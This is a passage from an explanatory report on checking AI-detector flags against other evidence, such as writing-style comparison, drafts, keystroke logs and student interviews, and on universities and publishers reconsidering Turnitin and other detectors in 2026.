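Running the essay through another detector is the easiest check but one of the weakest, because detectors share training methods and tend to make the same mistakes. Seven detectors, for example, all wrongly flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays. Detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* tested GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 that it had labelled AI. GPTZero agreed with 490 of the human labels but only 392 of the AI labels. Since nobody checked who wrote these articles, the disagreement does not show which detector was wrong.

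Bassett and colleagues list feedback, growing familiarity with a subject, illness and experimentation among the innocent reasons why a student's style may have changed since their earlier work. They also warn that a teacher who already suspects the student will notice the differences and overlook the similarities. Hao recommends planning for comparisons with earlier work by setting both take-home and supervised assignments, so that every student has recent samples of known origin. Supervised and take-home essays will differ in polish even when the same person wrote both.

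**Drafts and revision history.** A document that grew over two weeks, with false starts and deletions, is good evidence that the student wrote it. This evidence has become weaker since AI agents became able to write and revise a document in stages, which Bassett and colleagues say can leave a history indistinguishable from a person's. Missing drafts prove little, because many people write in one sitting or overwrite their files. If a school wants drafts, it should say so when it sets the assignment. The University of Kentucky's teaching centre, CELT, adds that collecting evidence of process can burden students and distract them from the task.

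**Keystroke records.** Typing rhythm varies much more between people than within one person. Hao and Fauss describe a study in which test takers' typical pause between keystrokes within a word correlated at 0.95 across two essays. A classical classifier used boosted trees on differences in typing to judge whether the same person had typed two essays. It was wrong for 4.7% of pairs typed by the same person and 4.7% of pairs typed by different people. Other classifiers distinguished copying from composing with more than 95% accuracy in a controlled experiment and more than 90% in large-scale tests.

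Those rates have the same base-rate problem. If 1% of 10,000 test takers are impostors, a system with a 4.7% error rate catches 95 of them and raises 465 false alarms. A keystroke log also shows only that someone copied a text, which may be the student's own handwritten draft. But the log does not depend on the wording, so when it supports a style-based flag, a reviewer has two sources of evidence that can fail for different reasons.

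Interviewing students about their argument tests whether they understand it. But someone who had a model write the essay can study it beforehand, and an honest student may freeze. Bassett and colleagues accept that a student's inability to discuss the work can be strong evidence, which is hard to reconcile with their rejection of nearly all other evidence. They say a teacher may make a conversation part of the assessment and fail a student who refuses. Once a misconduct investigation has begun, however, they say the student has a right to silence, and an admission under pressure does not show that the detector was right.

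GPTCollider, which Hao and Fauss built for fixed test questions, measures how much an essay overlaps with a pool of generated essays. Hao considers it a partial exception to the rule that detectors fail on mixed work, because whole generated passages can survive in an essay that a student has partly rewritten. A teacher who generates one essay and looks for a general resemblance is using a much weaker method. Bassett and colleagues point out that the assignment itself imposes a common structure, and that different markers will draw the line in different places. A testing organisation can avoid this inconsistency between markers by setting a threshold based on how much essays from before ChatGPT overlap with the pool, as it would for any other score. It should leave out phrases that come from the question.

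In some cases a school does not need to settle who wrote the text. Bassett and colleagues note that invented references are misconduct however they got there. They and the Kentucky centre both oppose hiding instructions in the assignment to reveal answers written by a model, because this relies on deceiving students.

### Practice in late 2026

Several American universities have turned detectors off or declined to buy them. The Kentucky centre does not recommend them for assessment, and its university holds no licence for one. Token Runner quotes similar positions from Yale, Cornell and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It also reports that Washington State University cancelled its contract in February. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the AI cases that reached the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence.

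Other universities left Turnitin for reasons that had little to do with accuracy. In July 2026 Turnitin announced changes to its user agreement that could have let it use student work to improve or develop AI tools. The University of Southampton declined to renew its contract, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026), although Turnitin denied the accusations. Newcastle and Westminster followed, as Luckhurst (2026) reports in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, and Newcastle will stop using Turnitin after the 2026–27 academic year. By late November University College London was also reconsidering its use of Turnitin, according to Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026).

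By early October, Turnitin had already postponed the changes to its user agreement until at least September 2027 (Carrillo, 2026, *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*). In the United States, Arcadia University suspended Turnitin's AI detector in June, and its notice to staff and students, *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026), also gives new contract terms as the reason. Turnitin sells plagiarism checking as well, so a university that leaves has not necessarily judged the AI detector unreliable.

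Publishers face a different decision, because an editor can turn down a manuscript without proving anything. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, temporarily stopped accepting submissions in 2023 after the monthly number doubled from about 1,100. He told NPR that he does not screen manuscripts with detectors, but that some detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he said. Rejecting a flagged manuscript without explanation spares the writer a public accusation, but it also keeps the writer from contesting the flag. In May, the Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the atmosphere around detectors to "witch hunts" and warned that an author could lose a contract and their reputation because of a false positive.

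Detector makers present their products as accurate but not conclusive. Pangram's *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection* gives a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 but says that no detector can be right every time. At that rate, the school with 10,000 essays would expect about one false flag, as long as its students write like the people whose texts the company tested. Pangram's chief executive told NPR that mistakes are more likely when there is little text. Turnitin says that it tests to keep false positives under 1% and accepts that it will miss some machine text as a result. Josh Johnston, its vice-president of AI, told Times Higher Education that a flag should start a conversation between teacher and student.
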